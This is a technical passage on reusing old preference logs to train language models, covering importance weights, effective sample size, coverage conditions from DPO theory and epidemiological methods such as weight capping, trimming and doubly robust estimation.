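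Real policies can move much further in one round. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two models to summarise posts in at most 53 tokens. The trained models ended up 45 and 69 nats from their reference models, or roughly one nat per token. At those distances, the formula gives an effective share of practically zero.

In the length example, weighting the ten long pairs by 90 and the rest by 0.101 gives an effective sample size of $1000^2/81{,}010$, or about 12. This number describes the precision of a weighted estimate. A reward model of the right form can learn more from the log, because it can be trained on all 1,000 records without weights.

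Some reinforcement learning methods divide the log-weight by the response's length to keep the weights near 1, but the result is no longer a density ratio. *VESPO* points out that a short and a long response with the same average log-weight per token then get equal weights, although their true weights differ. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) makes the same objection.

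### How far to trust the normal assumption

The log-weight is a sum over many tokens, and such sums often become approximately normal. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) proves that the log-weight does as responses get longer, provided the model samples at random from a limited context window. The paper also checks this result on 217,454 responses from a training run.

But the effective sample size depends on the far tail of the distribution, and a good fit in the middle does not guarantee a good fit there. For pairs of 200-token responses in the table, the average squared weight comes mostly from records about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one record in 100 million is that extreme. A developer with 100,000 comparisons would therefore usually be missing the heaviest records and compute an effective sample size in the low hundreds instead of 34, though even the higher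 figure is well under 1% of the log.

Measurements also show that log-weights are not always normally distributed. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the weights of single tokens while training a small Qwen3 model. At step 10, the measured effective sample size agreed with the formula for normally distributed log-weights. One step later, it was below half the batch, although the formula gives 74% for the measured mean log-weight of −0.15. By step 40, only 11% of tokens had a weight below 0.5, compared with the 28% that a normal distribution would imply. Most weights had barely changed and a few had changed a great deal, so a formula based on the average divergence can overestimate the effective sample size.

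Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the tail directly with a coverage profile in *The Coverage Principle*. Applied to a preference log, the profile is the share of the new model's responses that are at least $N$ times likelier under the new model than under the old one. With the normal assumption and 200 tokens, this share is about 10% for $N = 100$. The corresponding share for pairs of responses is about 42%.

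In their results on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between a trained model and its data grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not get worse. However, that model had been trained to imitate the distribution it was supposed to cover. An old logging policy is not trained to imitate later models, so there is little reason to expect that its coverage of their responses won't get worse with length.

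### Overlap when there are many covariates

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they adjust for many patient characteristics, or covariates. Adding covariates makes it more plausible that the analysis includes every reason behind the doctors' choice of treatment, but it also makes treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study the condition of strict overlap, under which every patient's propensity lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. Many modern estimators need it for their guarantees. With equal numbers of treated and untreated patients, strict overlap limits the KL divergence between the two groups to

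$$(1-2\eta)\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

This limit on the divergence stays the same however many covariates there are. The divergence is a sum, and each covariate adds the information it provides about treatment beyond the covariates before it. So as the number of covariates grows, the average contribution must shrink towards zero, or strict overlap fails.

For text, the covariates are the tokens and the treatment is the model that wrote them. With $\eta=0.01$, the divergence between the two models can be at most 4.5 nats. If they diverge by 0.01 nats per token, a single response reaches that limit after 450 tokens, and a pair reaches it after 225 tokens per response. Reusing a log requires only one side of the condition, an upper bound on how many times likelier the new model makes any response than the old model did. This helps very little, because a bound of 100 still limits the divergence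 to $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that under strict overlap no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a classifier guesses correctly 99% of the time whether the old or the new model wrote a response, $\eta$ can be at most 0.01. Under the normal assumption, the best possible classifier would be right about 84% of the time on the 200-token responses above and 92% on pairs. Its accuracy approaches 100% as responses get longer, even though the difference per token stays the same.

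Overlap is easier to achieve if only a few features matter. D'Amour and colleagues discuss two ways this could happen. Treatment could depend on the covariates only through a simple summary, so that overlap in the summary is enough. That seems unlikely for two language models, which can differ slightly at every token. Alternatively, the outcome could depend only on a simple summary. This resembles the latent positivity of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, and is the main reason an old log may be more useful than its weights suggest. If a new model writes "start" where the old one wrote "begin", the density ratio changes, but people's preferences probably don't. However, nobody has a complete list of the features people care about.

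### Logs from greedy decoding

Positivity fails outright if the old model always gave its single most likely answer, because every other answer then had a probability of 0. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, explain that production systems for translation and similar tasks often work this way to avoid showing users inferior outputs.

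Greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step, has the same effect. Top-p sampling, which gives the least likely tokens at each step zero probability, has it to a lesser degree. Under both methods, the response's actual probability differs from the one given by the model's softmax, so a developer who divides by the softmax probabilities gets the wrong weights. Greedy decoding also produces the same response to a prompt every time, so a preference log of greedy outputs has to pair responses from different models or settings.

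Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs that learning from such logs is impossible in general without some exploration. Their way around this is implicit exploration. The system gives only one translation of each sentence, but the same words recur in translations of other sentences, and users' ratings show in which contexts those words work. Earlier machine-translation research by Lawrence and colleagues used this idea in an objective called deterministic propensity matching. It sets the logging probability to 1 and maximises

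$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the user's rating of output $y_i$, between 0 and 1.

This objective has a trivial solution: give a probability of 1 to every logged output rated above zero, even those rated 0.1. Dividing by the total probability the new model gives to the logged outputs prevents this, because raising the probability of a bad output then lowers the relative share of the good ones. Lawrence and Riezler used this correction to train a semantic parser, which turns questions into database queries, on real human feedback from a deterministic log.

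In Lawrence and colleagues' translation experiments, the most successful objective also used a reward estimator, a model trained on the log to predict ratings for outputs not in the log. Kreutzer and colleagues report that an estimator trained on only a few hundred ratings significantly improved a translation system. A reward model in RLHF serves the same purpose. Both make learning possible by generalising from logged outputs to others, which does not depend on weighting.

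### Global and partial coverage

Learning theory measures overlap with a coverage coefficient. One version is the largest density ratio over all prompts and responses. Another, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use, is the average ratio over the target policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

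$C^\pi$ equals the average squared weight over the logging policy's responses, so $1/C^\pi$ is the effective share of a large log. In the length example, with pairs in place of responses, the largest ratio is 90 and the average is 81. The effective share is therefore $1/81$, or the same 12 records in 1,000.

Song and colleagues study how much coverage different methods need when the log's responses come from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Global coverage means that the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is at most some constant for every policy $\pi$ that training might produce. Partial coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model.

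The counterexample has no prompt and three possible responses. The reference policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$. Suppose it generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, both have a true reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy is then the reference policy.

Suppose DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ ends with an implied reward, $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, of −0.1 instead of 0 for both logged responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each then has a probability of $0.5\,e^{-1}$, or 18%, and the remaining 63% goes to $y_3$, which nobody has judged. Because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity. The DPO loss does not reflect this problem because it depends only on the difference between the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which is correct.

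Reinforcement learning avoids this because the policy generates responses during training and the KL penalty applies to them. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, no score can offset an infinite penalty. More generally, the reference policy has zero penalty, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference, which is at most $2R'$. Its KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$. This training requires no new human judgements, because the reward model scores the new responses.

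However, the guarantee can be weak. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20 nats, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios. Their assumption about which policy generated the log also matters in later rounds. If a developer measures the penalty from the latest policy but trains the reward model on a log from two rounds earlier, the penalty keeps the new policy close to the latest one rather than to the responses people judged.

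Song and colleagues also tested a fix called HyPO, which trains on the old comparisons with the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty on newly generated responses. With the larger of their summarisation models, it reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO can therefore correct part of DPO's weakness on a fixed log without new labels.

### Later results on how much coverage is needed

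In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) dispute both parts of Song and colleagues' result for DPO. They question whether DPO training would produce the policy in the counterexample, since Song and colleagues show only that such a policy is compatible with accurate rewards on the logged responses. They also show that global coverage is not enough when the policy is misspecified.

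In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy produces each with probability 1/3, so coverage is excellent. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns to make the first more likely, which necessarily makes the second, the best of the three, less likely. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities end at about 67%, 9% and 24%, and the policy's average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have made the second more likely.

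The two papers are consistent, because Song and colleagues assume that DPO learns accurate rewards for the responses in the log, which is impossible in the example of Gopalan and colleagues. The failure there is bias from a model that is too simple, which good coverage does not prevent.

Huang and colleagues show that learning from a fixed log does not always require global coverage. They change one function in DPO's loss so that it penalises the density ratio itself as well as its logarithm. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the ordinary KL penalty allows the best policy to make a response up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times more likely than before. The new penalty limits this to roughly 11 times. The number of comparisons needed is then proportional to $C^{\pi}$ for the policy they want to match, instead of the worst value over all policies. Their method is a form of pessimism,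 which means distrusting high estimated rewards where the log has little data. The proof assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and Huang and colleagues show that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences.

For objectives with a KL penalty, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that covering the optimal policy is both sufficient and necessary for learning at the fastest rate, and extends its results to comparisons. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same condition in a simpler setting. An old log therefore needs to cover the good responses a new model might give, but not the bad ones if the training method is pessimistic enough.

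Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF, DPO and DPO with fresh data can each outperform the others, depending on whether the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified. When only a few features determine the reward, RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the strongest theoretical case for new data in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They compare DPO on a fixed log with DPO that collects a batch from the current policy in every round and trains only on that batch. Both need a first batch about as large as the coverage coefficient $C$ to learn anything. After that, the updated policy is closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target's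 parameters, the fixed log needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Fresh batches need a total of about the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting point. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give 100,000 comparisons for the fixed log and about 3,900 for fresh batches.

These results assume a simple class of policies that contains the target, and they do not test whether adding the old batches to the new one would help or hurt. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough, with no dependence on $C$, if half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed in advance to cover all the relevant features. An ordinary old log has no such design, because it contains whatever responses an earlier model wrote.

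### How to check the overlap of a log

A developer who saved the old model can compute the weights and their effective sample size directly. It helps to compute them separately for each batch and type of prompt, because the old and new models may overlap well on short factual answers but not on essays. As a check, the average weight should be close to 1, and an average far below that usually means the log lacks the responses the new model tends to give. For pairs of 800-token responses at 0.01 nats per token, the average in a log of 100,000 comparisons would typically be only about 0.1.

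The largest share of the total weight is easier to interpret. If one record has a share $m$, the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/m^2$, so a single record with 30% of the weight limits it to 11. In the length example, the largest share is only 9%, but the ten heaviest records together have 90% of the weight. One wrong label among those ten would noticeably change the weighted reward model.

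If the old model is no longer available, the developer can train a classifier to separate old responses from new ones to the same prompts, using equal numbers of each. High accuracy on held-out responses proves poor overlap. At 95% accuracy, $\eta$ can be at most 0.05, so some responses must be at least 19 times as likely under one model as under the other. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of good overlap, because a better classifier might have found a difference. The developer should also check which features the classifier relies on. A stock opening phrase can reveal which model wrote each response without affecting which response people prefer, while a difference in length or caution probably does affect their preferences.

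The most direct test is to collect a small batch of comparisons between the new model's responses and measure how often the old reward model predicts people's choices. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, and the labels would cost roughly \$400 to \$4,000. Comparing this accuracy with the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the old log shows how much it has dropped. A large drop can come from poor coverage, a misspecified reward model or changed preferences. Having current raters judge some old pairs again helps show whether preferences have changed.

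This test can also show that a log with a tiny effective sample size is still useful. In the length example, the unweighted linear reward model predicts 94% of choices in the old log but only 14% of choices between the new policy's responses. The model with the squared term predicts 95% of both, using the same log with the same effective sample size of 12. The result applies only to the policy that wrote the fresh pairs, so the developer has to repeat the test as training changes the policy further.

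## Capping large weights: what epidemiological simulations found

When a few records hold nearly all the weight, the simplest remedy is to cap the weights. Cole and Hernán (2008), in *Constructing Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models*, did this with the records of HIV patients to estimate how starting antiretroviral therapy changes the amount of virus in the blood. They truncated the weights at increasingly tight percentiles and compared the resulting estimates. At the tightest setting, every weight equals the median, which is the same as using no weights. Tighter truncation therefore reduces noise but corrects less of the bias, and the analyst has to decide where to stop.

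### How a cap trades variance for bias

To truncate weights, the analyst picks a limit (a fixed number or a percentile of the weights), lowers every larger weight to that limit and refits the model. A "1–99" truncation also raises the lowest 1% of weights to the first percentile, but this usually matters much less. Analysts who work with propensities often set a minimum propensity instead. A minimum of 0.05 has the same effect as capping the inverse propensity at 20.

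The bias has a simple form. Under a cap $C$, a record that the old model produced with probability $p_{\text{log}}$ and the new one would produce with probability $p_{\text{new}}$ counts in proportion to

$$p_{\text{log}}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{log}}},\,C\right)=\min\big(p_{\text{new}},\;C\,p_{\text{log}}\big)$$

With capped weights, the logged data represents a policy somewhere between the old one and the new one. More data makes the estimate for that intermediate policy more precise, but does not bring the policy closer to the new one.

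Statisticians usually judge the tradeoff between bias and variance by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. By this measure, a cap helps when it reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared bias.

In the length example, the 990 short pairs each have a weight of 0.101 and the ten long pairs each have a weight of 90. A cap of 10 cuts the long pairs' total weight from 900 to 100 and leaves the short pairs' total at 100. The two groups then count equally, although the target policy would produce nine long pairs for every short one. Because they push the slope in opposite directions, the linear reward model ends up with a slope of 0 and no preference about length.

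| Cap on the weights | Effective sample size | Slope of the linear reward model | Average loss on the target policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −1.8 | 0.40 |
| 44 | 15 | −1.3 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 18 | −1.0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 87 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 602 | 1.9 | 1.78 |

These figures use expected proportions. In a real log, the longer response would most likely be chosen in at most one of the ten long pairs. One such choice moves the slope from −2.3 to −1.5 with full weights, and from about −0.1 to 0.1 with a cap of 10. The capped estimate therefore varies much less, but around the wrong value. The reward model with a squared term is unaffected because it needs no weights.

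Percentile caps can give badly wrong results here. A cap at the 98th percentile would set all 1,000 weights to 0.101 and reproduce the unweighted model's slope of 2.8. The 99th percentile, which many analysts regard as a mild cap, falls exactly on the boundary between the two kinds of pair, so the result depends on how the software interpolates.

### Capping as a repair for wrong propensities

Lee and colleagues tested caps on simulated data, where the true treatment effect was known to be −0.4. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of three scenarios. Each dataset had 500 people, a treatment that about half of them received, and ten covariates, four of which affected both the treatment and the outcome. In the simplest scenario, the covariates affected the chance of treatment in a purely additive way. The most complex scenario added ten interactions and three squared terms.

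Lee and colleagues estimated the propensities in four ways, including logistic regression with no interactions or squared terms, random forests, and boosted trees (many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones). They gave treated people a weight of 1 and untreated people a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated propensity, so that the untreated group resembled the treated one. They then capped the largest weights at every percentile from the 99th down to the 50th.

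In the complex scenario, the estimate using uncapped weights from logistic regression missed the true effect by 30.3%. Capping the weights at the 87th percentile cut the bias to 6.5% and the standard error from 0.102 to 0.080. Capping is usually expected to reduce variance at the expense of more bias, but here it reduced both. In the middle scenario, the best cap was at the 95th percentile and reduced the bias from 17.7% to 7.8%. In the simplest scenario, where the logistic regression had the right form, the uncapped estimate had little bias. Capping at a lower percentile than the best one raised the bias substantially for every method in every scenario.

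Boosted trees gained nothing from a cap in any scenario, but they also produced few extreme weights, so this result alone doesn't show why capping helped logistic regression. Random forests are more informative because their weights in the complex scenario were about as extreme as those of logistic regression, with a maximum of 177 compared with 98 for logistic regression. Yet the best cap only reduced their bias from 11.6% to 9.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main problem was systematic error in some of logistic regression's propensity estimates, rather than large weights themselves, and that capping limited the damage from the worst of those errors. They advise improving the propensity model before resorting to a cap.

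### Treatments decided visit by visit

In long-running studies, doctors decide on treatment at every visit, and a patient's weight is the product of one factor per visit. In *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, Spreafico (2025) simulated two such studies in which some patients were almost always treated.

The first simulation imitates a Swiss HIV cohort. Doctors check patients at every fifth of 40 time points, and patients who start therapy stay on it. To create poor overlap, Spreafico gave each patient a random propensity and set two parameters. The first is the CD4 count, a measure of immune health, below which a patient counts as being in poor health. The second is the share of patients whose treatment is still left to chance when they are in poor health; the rest always start treatment at that point. Without a cap, the average estimated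 survival curves were close to the truth when this share was 80%. With a 1–99 truncation, a share of 50% was enough.

Spreafico looked more closely at a severe case with 500 patients and a threshold of 400 cells per microlitre, where treatment in poor health was still a matter of chance for only 10% of patients. These are the results over 1,000 datasets for the coefficient measuring the immediate effect of treatment. Its true value is −1.5.

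| Truncation | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | −0.32 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1–99 | −1.23 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5–95 | −0.27 | 1.23 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

The mild cap cut the total error by about a third. The tighter cap gave the steadiest estimates but the largest total error. A coefficient of −1.5 means that starting treatment reduces the odds of dying in the next interval by 78%, while −0.27 means a reduction of only 24%. In severe cases, the estimates suggested that patients who were never treated would live longer than those always treated, and capping strengthened this reversal. The largest weights belonged to the few patients who went untreated in poor health, who were the main evidence about what happens without treatment to patients in that condition.

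The second simulation had five visits, let patients start and stop treatment, and used a different survival model. Spreafico recommends the 1–99 truncation based on both studies, because the tighter 5–95 truncation again added bias. However, although 5–95 was the worst choice in the first study, in the second it had the lowest root mean squared error at all five time points for the effect of current treatment with 500 patients. At the last time point, its error was 0.681, compared with 0.834 for 1–99 and 0.969 without a cap, even though its bias was 0.168, compared with 0.013 without a cap.

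Some of the error in these simulations, including the part that persisted in larger samples, may come from wrong propensities, as in the simulations of Lee and colleagues. Spreafico describes the propensity model as correctly specified, so that all the error comes from rare treatment patterns, but this seems inconsistent with the simulation's rules. In the severe case of the first study, a patient whose CD4 count is just under 400 at the first visit starts treatment with a probability of $0.9+0.1\times0.5$, or 95%. For a patient just over 400, the probability is 50%. The fitted logistic curve changes smoothly with the CD4 count and can't reproduce that jump.

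### Doubly robust estimation

A cap works on the weights alone. Another response to unstable weights is to use them only to correct the errors of a second model, one that predicts outcomes directly. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, compare four ways of doing this. The best-known is augmented inverse probability weighting. Applied to a preference log, it could estimate how often people would choose the longer response among pairs written by the new model:

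$$\hat V=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat p(z_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(c_i-\hat p(z_i)\big)$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are new pairs that nobody has judged, and $\hat p(z)$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the longer response wins. The second sum runs over the old log, where $c_i$ is 1 if the person chose the longer response and 0 otherwise. The first term is the reward model's estimate. The second is its average error on the old log, weighted so that the log resembles the new model's pairs.

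The estimate is doubly robust, which means that it is right on average if either the reward model or the weights are right. If $p(z)$ is the true probability, $w$ the correct weight and $\tilde w$ the weight actually used, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(\tilde w-w)\,(p-\hat p)\big]$$

and it vanishes if either factor is zero everywhere.

In the length example, the true figure is 13.8%, but the unweighted linear reward model predicts 94.4%. Its predictions are about one percentage point too low on the short pairs and 90 points too high on the long pairs. With full weights, the correction is about −80.6 points, which brings the estimate to 13.8%. A cap of 10 reduces the correction to −8.9 points, and the estimate becomes 85%. If the reward model has the squared term, its expected error is zero on both kinds of pair, and the estimate is 13.8% under any cap. Capping deliberately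 makes the weights wrong, so the estimate is only guaranteed to be right if the reward model is right. However, the cap does harm only where the reward model is wrong about heavily weighted records.

Zhang and colleagues tested caps in a simulation with four settings. The covariates' effects on the treatment and on the outcome were each either linear or exponential. The default analysis assumed linear effects, so the treatment model and the outcome model were each right in two settings and wrong in two. Samples ranged from 500 to 5,000 people, with 1,000 repetitions each, and runs with two million people showed which biases would remain however large the sample. The researchers set lower limits of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.05 on the propensities, with matching upper limits just below 1.

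The floor of 0.01, which limits the weights to 100, never made an estimate less accurate, and it consistently helped when the propensity model was correct. The floor of 0.05 also helped in many small samples, but in some conditions it left a bias that persisted even in samples of two million people. The bias affected plain weighting when both models were correct, and both plain weighting and the doubly robust methods when only the outcome model was wrong. In both settings, the propensities were correct before the floor changed them. The bias was already making the estimates less accurate in samples of 5,000 people.

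When only the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust estimates were off by at most 0.04 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 for the direct prediction. When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimates were off by at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.18 for the methods that rely on one model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result with both models wrong to errors that happened to cancel. The bias formula contains a product of two errors, so other errors could just as well compound.

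Regression weighted by the inverse propensity, one of the four methods, beat augmented weighting in most settings. It fits the outcome model with weights and then averages its predictions, which is close to training a reward model on a weighted log. Its guarantee covers only the average prediction, though. In the length example, the fully weighted linear model gives the correct 13.8% for the target policy's pairs as a whole but is badly wrong about the short ones, so it is adequate for reporting a win rate but not for training a policy.

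### Choosing the limit from the data

None of these simulations gives a percentile that works everywhere. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) calls both capping and dropping records ad hoc, since the cut-offs depend mostly on the analyst's habits and intuition. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (2017) argues that nobody can know the best limit in advance, because it depends on the data and on how the analyst estimates the propensities and the effect. It proposes treating the truncation percentile as a tuning parameter and using the data to select it.

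Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, had earlier proposed choosing the cap with the smallest estimated mean squared error. In their example with real data, the estimated gain in efficiency over using no cap was 7%, which was enough to make a non-significant finding significant. Lee and colleagues worry about this kind of result when analysts choose the cap by hand, because they could keep adjusting it until they get the answer they want. An automatic rule fixed beforehand prevents this. For a reward model, the equivalent precaution is to choose the cap on one set of fresh comparisons and report accuracy on another.

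Gruber and colleagues proposed a simpler rule in 2022 that depends only on the number of records $n$. It caps the weights at

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\ln n}{5}$$

which is about 28 for 500 records, 44 for 1,000 and 728 for 100,000. The reasoning is that variance falls as the data grow while the bias from a fixed cap does not, so a larger dataset can afford a higher limit. A percentile has no such property, since a cap at the 95th percentile changes 5% of the weights however many records there are. In the length example the rule's limit of 44 keeps the slope negative, at −1.3, and costs little in average loss. It also gains little, raising the effective sample size only from 12 to 15. Gruber and colleagues designed the rule for estimating the effect of a single treatment decision, so there is no guarantee that it suits density ratios over hundreds of tokens.

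### What carries over to preference logs

The large reduction in bias that Lee and colleagues found is probably the result that carries over least to RLHF. Capping reduced bias there because a crude model had estimated the propensities badly. A developer who kept the old model doesn't have to estimate the logging probabilities, so there are few such errors for a cap to correct. Zhang and colleagues' simulations with a correct propensity model are a closer comparison on this point. In those, a mild cap still helped, but a strong one left a lasting bias.

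If the old model is gone, the developer has to estimate the density ratio, and capping may correct some of the estimate's errors, as it did for logistic regression. But in simulations of genetic studies, *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* found that inverse probability weighting increased the bias when the original bias was moderate and the model used to estimate the weights was wrong. The developer should therefore compare the weighted reward model with an unweighted one on fresh preference pairs before relying on any cap.

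Capping also reduces variance in a preference log, and the reduction can be far larger than in any of these simulations. The largest weight in Lee and colleagues' simulations was 177. For two responses of 200 tokens each, from models that differ by 0.01 nats per token, the weights that contribute most to the variance are around 160,000 if the log-weights are normally distributed. The table below shows how a cap would affect a log of 100,000 such comparisons under the same assumption. The middle column gives the share of the new model's pairs that the capped log under-represents because their weight is above the cap.

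| Cap on the weights | New model's pairs with too little weight | 100,000 comparisons count as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34 |
| 728 | 18% | 600 |
| 100 | 42% | 2,000 |
| 10 | 73% | 7,400 |

A cap of 728 multiplies the effective sample size by almost 18 and leaves most of the new model's pairs with their proper weight. With a cap of 10, the weighted log is reasonably precise but gives too little weight to nearly three quarters of what the new model writes. Those pairs are much more likely under the new model than under the old one, so the developer most needs to judge them correctly. How much this matters depends on the reward model, as the squared term in the length example shows. RLHF researchers have mostly flattened their weights with an exponent instead, which involves a similar compromise.

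Of the simulations, Spreafico's most closely resemble long conversations, where the weight has a factor for every earlier reply, just as a patient's weight has one for every visit. With each visit, the range of the weights widened and capping helped less. In the second simulation, the 5–95 truncation reduced the root mean squared error for current treatment by 42% at the first time point and by 30% at the fifth. Spreafico advises checking the weights separately at each visit, and a developer can do the same for each turn of a conversation. The further the average weight moves from 1 after capping, the more of the correction the cap has removed. In the length example, a cap of 10 lowers the average to 0.2.

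## Dropping records or changing the question: other answers to poor overlap

Capping the weights keeps every record but introduces errors into the largest weights. Epidemiologists also deal with poor overlap by removing records, or by weighting the data towards people for whom there is plenty of evidence. Both methods make estimates more stable but change the population the estimates describe. Other methods keep the original population and fill the gap in the data with an assumption or information from elsewhere.

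These methods carry over to a preference log if the two models take the place of the two treatments. Suppose the developer samples as many unlabelled pairs from the new model as the log contains and mixes them with the logged pairs. The probability that the new model wrote a given pair is then

$$e=\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{log}}+p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{w}{1+w}$$

where $w$ is the pair's density ratio. In what follows, $e$ plays the part of the propensity. A pair that both models are equally likely to write has $e=0.5$, and a pair with a weight of 9 has $e=0.9$. In the length example, $e$ is 0.092 for the short pairs and 0.989 for the long ones.

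### Keeping the middle of the range

*Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (Yang and Ding, 2017) gives a simple example of trimming. Patients with stage I breast cancer have never received a certain chemotherapy, so clinicians exclude them and study patients with stages II to IV. Trimming by propensity applies the same idea when nobody can name the group to exclude in advance. The best-known rule, which Crump and colleagues proposed in 2009, keeps only people with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, whichever treatment they received.

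The rule comes from an argument about variance. If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, a person with propensity $e$ adds to the variance of a weighted estimate in proportion to

$$g(e)=\frac1e+\frac1{1-e}=\frac{1}{e(1-e)}$$

which is 4 at a propensity of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01. Dropping people with a high $g$ reduces the average noise but leaves fewer people. If the analyst keeps a share $P$ of the sample and $g$ averages $\bar g$ among them, the variance is proportional to $\bar g/P$. Adding a few more people lowers it only if their $g$ is below $2\bar g$. When propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best range turns out to be almost exactly 0.1 to 0.9. The argument picks out the group whose average effect the data can estimate most precisely, and it ignores whether anyone wanted to know about that group.

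Yang and Ding point out that the cut-off also depends on the sample, because the analyst usually has to estimate the propensities. Standard analyses ignore the resulting uncertainty and draw conclusions only about the people who happened to stay in. Yang and Ding replace the sharp cut-off with a weight that falls steeply but smoothly from 1 to 0. The bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data, then gives valid margins of error for conclusions about everyone in the wider population whose propensity lies in the range.

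In their simulations with 500 people, the smooth weights reduced the variance only slightly. Getting the propensity model wrong mattered far more. In one scenario, the true effect among people with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 was 5.96, but every estimate was near 9. Even with a correct outcome model, a doubly robust estimate was 1.49 when the true effect was 1.37. Double robustness doesn't help much here, because a wrong propensity model selects the wrong people. A developer who no longer has the old model, and must estimate $e$ with a classifier, faces the same problem.

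Keeping only propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 would remove every record in the length example, since both kinds of pair fall outside that range. A one-sided rule suits a developer better, because the developer's question concerns only the new model's pairs. Yang and Ding suggest trimming only propensities close to 1 in the analogous case, where the question concerns only the people who received the treatment. Dropping records with a weight above 10, which means $e$ above 0.91, removes the ten long pairs and keeps the 990 short ones. The linear reward model then has a slope of 3.0, steeper than the 2.8 it had without weights, even though the target policy's answers are already too long.

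Trimming also ruins the reward model with a squared term, because it removes the ten long pairs, which were the only evidence that an answer can be too long. A cap of 10 leaves that model intact.

Dropping the records with the highest weights can remove most of a log's relevance to the new model while hardly shrinking the log. Suppose the old and new models differ by 0.01 nats per token, each response in a pair is 200 tokens long, and the log-weights are normally distributed. Dropping pairs with weights above 10 then removes 1.3% of the records, but such pairs make up 73% of those the new model generates.

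### Dropping patients who got the unexpected treatment

Stürmer and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2010 because they worried about unmeasured differences between patients. If the records indicate that a patient almost certainly should have received a drug but didn't, the patient may have been too frail for it, and the records may not show that. Weighting makes this problem worse because it gives these patients the most influence.

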